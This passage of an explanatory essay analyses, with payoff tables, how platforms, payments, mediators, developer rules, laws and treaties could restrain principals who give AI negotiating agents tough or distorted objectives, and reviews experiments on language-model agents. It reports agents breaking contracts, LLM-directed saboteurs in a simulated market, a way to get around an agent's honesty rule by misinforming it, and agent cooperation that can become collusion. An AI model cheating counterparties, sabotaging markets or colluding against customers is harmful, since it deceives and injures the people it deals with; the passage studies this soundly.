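| **Player 2 uses expensive, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2 uses cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Player 2 uses expensive, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2 uses cheap, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 earns more with the cheap model whatever player 2 does, and player 2 always earns the most with the cheap model and the tool. They each earn 3.90, although both would earn more if they used expensive models without the tool.

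If a platform bans the tool, both players still choose cheap models, and player 1 gets 4.62 while player 2 gets 3.85. Their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table, but player 2 loses 0.05 and would oppose the ban. Player 1 gains 0.72, so he could compensate her and still be better off. Banning the cheap models as well would leave both players better off than with no ban, but their total would be 8.14, lower than with the tool ban alone. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that an intervention can leave somebody worse off, and suggest that designers could require that nobody loses.

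A platform could limit objectives in the same way. When principals splitting 100 could tell their delegates to hold out for either 40 or 60, each averaged 48 in the randomised equilibrium. If the platform banned minimums above 40, each would get 50. But the platform would have to know which minimums are distortions. A seller with a real offer of 60 elsewhere is right to refuse 45, but the cap would force her agent to accept it.

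### Payments and recommendations

A platform can also change the payoffs. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two players choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 3. If both choose the structured format, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2.

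Suppose the platform promises player 1 a bonus of 6 if he chooses ordinary language and player 2 doesn't. He would then get 4 from the mismatch, more than the 3 he would get by switching to her format, so ordinary language is his best choice whatever she does. She therefore chooses it too, and the platform never has to pay the bonus. The promise prevents a mismatch, but it also gives player 1 the outcome he prefers.

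A fine could similarly remove the reason to send a distorted delegate in Chicken. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves must pay 1.5. Going straight against a driver who swerves then yields 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 from swerving, so two faithful delegates both swerve. A delegate that always goes straight would earn its principal only 2.5 against a faithful one, so neither principal wants to send one, and the fine is never collected.

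The platform can do this by seeing who swerved, without reading anyone's instructions. It also needs to know the payoffs, since a fine below 1 would be too small. Bargaining is harder to police this way, because a 70–30 split could result from a distorted objective or from a seller who had a good alternative.

Payments also require someone who can collect and pay out money. Madmon and Tennenholtz think this is plausible on commercial platforms that already charge for computing or data, but not in open-source or decentralised systems.

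A mediator could also work with less power, by only making recommendations. The mediator could toss a coin to decide whether to privately tell both parties to use ordinary language or tell both to use the structured format. Each party gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the advice if the other follows it. The parties only have to trust the mediator's coin toss and expect each other to follow the recommendation.

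The same method could help principals choosing delegates in Chicken. If the mediator picks one of them at random to send a distorted delegate and tells the other to send a faithful one, each averages 2.5, compared with 4/3 when they randomise separately. But a principal who has already visibly sent a tough delegate gets 4 and would gain nothing from a mediator. Recommendations also can't help the owners of firms that choose quantities. If the mediator told an owner to pay her manager for profit, she would ignore the advice because she would earn more by paying him for sales.

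### What developers' rules cover

Companies that train language models can limit the agents people build with those models. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, says that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent their interests. Claude should also generally follow a business's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them.

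An order to refuse any offer below 40 seems compatible with these rules. The agent can follow it without lying, and businesses have many legitimate reasons to set a minimum price. The rules therefore restrict deception much more than tough bargaining.

Restricting deception may even make toughness more effective. If a buyer knew that Claude wouldn't lie about its minimum, he could believe the minimum it stated, so the seller would gain by setting a high one. An auditor who fined sellers for false claims had the same effect. The effect would be weaker if Claude followed the rule unreliably, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

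The seller can also get around an honesty rule by falsely telling her agent that she has another offer, which the agent will honestly repeat to the buyer. Like the bid cap in Dube's experiment, the rule gives her a reason to misinform her own agent.

Anthropic generally prefers to train Claude to use good judgment rather than follow strict rules, although it accepts that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. An agent that uses judgment may commit its user less firmly than one that follows rules. Anthropic wants Claude to consider its users' final goals as well as their immediate requests, so Claude might conclude that a seller who told it to hold out for 40 would rather have 30 than nothing. But Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to make their own decisions, which is a reason to follow the instruction.

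OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets top-level rules for its models and defaults that users or developers can override. A default against tough objectives would achieve little, because the users it was meant to restrain would override it. OpenAI can also change the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce a revision in August.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which give the company some means of detecting when its models break the rules. But testing a model can't show whether a user who told her agent to refuse an offer of 30 would have accepted it herself.

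Each company's rules bind the other side's agent only if that agent runs on the company's models. Anthropic's rules don't cover all of its own models, because it wrote them for its general-access models and has others for specialised uses.

### Platform terms and the law

A marketplace can set rules for everyone who trades on it. Madmon and Tennenholtz give the example of a trading platform that forbids certain types of orders because manipulators use them. A platform could read the instructions given to agents it runs for its users, but if users bring their own agents, it sees only the agents' offers and refusals.

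Platforms' current terms mostly address problems other than distorted objectives. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has prohibited AI agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. This doesn't restrain a buyer's agent that bargains hard, because a person has to review its purchases but not its refusals. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may also have mixed incentives to limit hard bargaining, since it loses its commission when talks fail but earns more when sellers get higher prices.

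A law can bind competitors whichever platform or language model they use. Recent laws on pricing algorithms address weakened competition rather than toughness. Firms that let the same software set their prices in effect share a delegate, which can keep prices high for all of them. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids firms to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 forbids landlords to set rents with software that combines data from several owners and recommends terms to them.

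Courts can order firms to hand over code and messages, so investigators can detect a breach once they have a reason to look. But the laws would probably not stop owners of competing firms from separately giving their agents objectives that make the agents compete less aggressively. When firms compete on price, this can raise prices without shared software or an agreement.

American labour law comes closer to limiting toughness itself. Employers and unions must bargain in good faith, although neither has to make concessions. In 1960 General Electric made its unions an offer it considered fair and publicised its refusal to change it. A federal appeals court ruled in 1969 that the company had bargained in bad faith, partly because its publicity had made it unable to back down. Schelling might have described this publicity as a commitment. The law bound both sides and the breach was public, but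 the ruling still came nine years after the offer. Such a slow ruling would do little to restrain an agent that finishes a negotiation in minutes.

### Agreements between states

Because no court can reliably enforce limits on governments, such limits usually have to be reciprocal. The World Trade Organization (WTO) forbids most export subsidies on industrial goods. The ban binds all members, so it can stop a subsidy race that would leave exporting countries worse off. A subsidy is hard to hide for long, since the government has to pay it and competitors notice the lower prices. Countries can retaliate against a breach if the WTO approves, but governments have been able to stall cases since its appeals body stopped working in 2019.

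A military AI system's objective is much easier to hide. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they announced no way to verify that they do. Even an inspector who found a person in charge could not easily tell whether that person would overrule the AI system.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar problem among its scenarios for language models. A defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons, while a rival country makes the same choice. The minister's worst outcome is to accept the limits while the rival quietly ignores them. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended pressing ahead. If one country had followed Claude's recommendation and the other Grok's, the first would have got its worst outcome.

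### Testing contracts and mediators

Three recent experiments tested contracts and mediators on AI agents, but none limited the agents' objectives. They are relevant because a principal has less reason to distort her agent's objective if a selfish but faithful agent can already cooperate.

Tewolde and colleagues matched their six language models in every pairing or group and told each model to maximise its own points. The games included a Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player version in which each player can contribute to a shared fund. The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use, and the software enforced the winning design. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved on average.

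| Rule added to the games | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Players see their new partners' past play, and that of those partners' partners | 23% |
| Players see only their new partners' past play | 32% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| Players sign contracts for payments to each other | 80% |

In theory, all these rules can support full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the language models used them.

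Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the language models that earned the most. Without added rules, the switching lowered the share of the gain from 7% to 2% because it drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repeated meetings, mediators or contracts, the switching raised the share to at least 99%. So selfish users might choose cooperative agents if the rules made cooperation in their interest. But the simulated users could only choose among six existing models, all with the same selfish instructions, and couldn't design a tougher agent to exploit the others.

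Cobben and colleagues tested unenforced rules by adding a description of a contract or mediator to the agents' prompts. They used 1,535 scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote around six simple games. Without a rule, agents chose the outcome with the highest combined payoff 62% of the time across the six language models in this part of the study. Describing a mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, and describing a contract raised it by 3.

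In Chicken, the contracts increased crashes from 6% to 38%. The models learned from the prompt that the other party would swerve, so they often went straight. An enforced contract would have stopped both sides from going straight. The result suggests that a limit can do harm when each side believes it binds only the other.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) found that enforced contracts can also do badly. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 produced and bartered three goods for 200 rounds. An agent could cheat by accepting a trade and keeping the other side's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, Ng and Shen added agents that always cheated, until there were 16.

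The honest agents earned an average total of 1,209 when they could only talk to each other, and 1,556 when a mediator carried out trades that both sides delegated to it. With contracts they earned only 1,130, although a party that broke one had to pay the other twice the value of a good. Agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due, and many wouldn't sign any. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk.

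Ng and Shen also tried an automatic regulator, which fined and eventually suspended agents that cheated in more than 40% of their recent trades or kept cheating the same partner. Honest agents earned 1,288 and shared the gains more equally than with the mediator. The regulator resembles a platform rule, and it monitored agents' behavior without examining their objectives.

Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so small differences, such as the 7% gap between contracts and talking alone, may be due to chance. When they replaced the simple cheats with agents that a language model directed to sabotage the market, honest agents earned 14% more than before. Ng and Shen suggest that these first, clumsy saboteurs helped by trading more, but chance could also explain the increase. Their strongest saboteurs cut honest agents' earnings by 13%, but the market did not collapse.

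A mediator who acts for the players could in principle deter them from sending tough delegates, as well as from cheating. In Chicken, it could promise to swerve for both drivers if both let it drive, and to go straight if only one does. If your rival uses the mediator, you get a payoff of 3 by using it too and at most 1 by driving yourself. But if your rival has visibly sent a car that will never swerve, using the mediator would make you crash, so you do better to swerve on your own. The mediator therefore protects you only if your rival can't commit first.

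### Who loses from a limit

A limit that binds only one side can leave that side worse off than no limit. Suppose a rule requires faithful delegates. The table uses the earlier results to compare your payoff with your rival's. The firms' profits are in thousandths.

| | No limit | Limit on you alone | Limit on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, with principals who randomise | 1.33, 1.33 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
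| Firms that choose quantities | 20, 20 | 16, 31 | 28, 28 |
| Firms that set prices | 260, 260 | 259, 251 | 250, 250 |

In the first two rows, each side would do better if both were limited but worse if only it were. If a developer restricted its agents' objectives, its customers would be in the middle column whenever they faced someone using another company's models.

If a developer limits how hard its language models bargain, customers who want tougher agents could switch to another company's models or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. A platform could keep those agents out by admitting only agents from developers that enforce the limit, but sellers who profit from tough bargaining might move to a platform without that rule.

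A limit can also protect firms at their customers' expense. If firms that choose quantities asked a regulator to require faithful AI agents, they would in effect be asking for higher prices. The same rule would lower prices among firms that compete on price, so the regulator would need to know how the firms compete. Discussing their own results, Tewolde and colleagues similarly warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion against everyone else.

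A ban on all distorted objectives would also rule out useful ones, such as target contracts in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the shop owner's surrogate goal.

A platform could instead allow a distorted objective only if the other side agreed to it in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, your rival would accept your target contract because she would get 3 instead of 2. In Chicken, she would never agree to face a car that always goes straight. This test is similar to Madmon and Tennenholtz's suggestion that nobody should lose from an intervention. The platform wouldn't need to know whether an objective was distorted, only whether the other side objected. However, the test would not protect anyone outside the deal. For example, two owners who choose quantities could agree to contracts that raise prices without their customers having any say.
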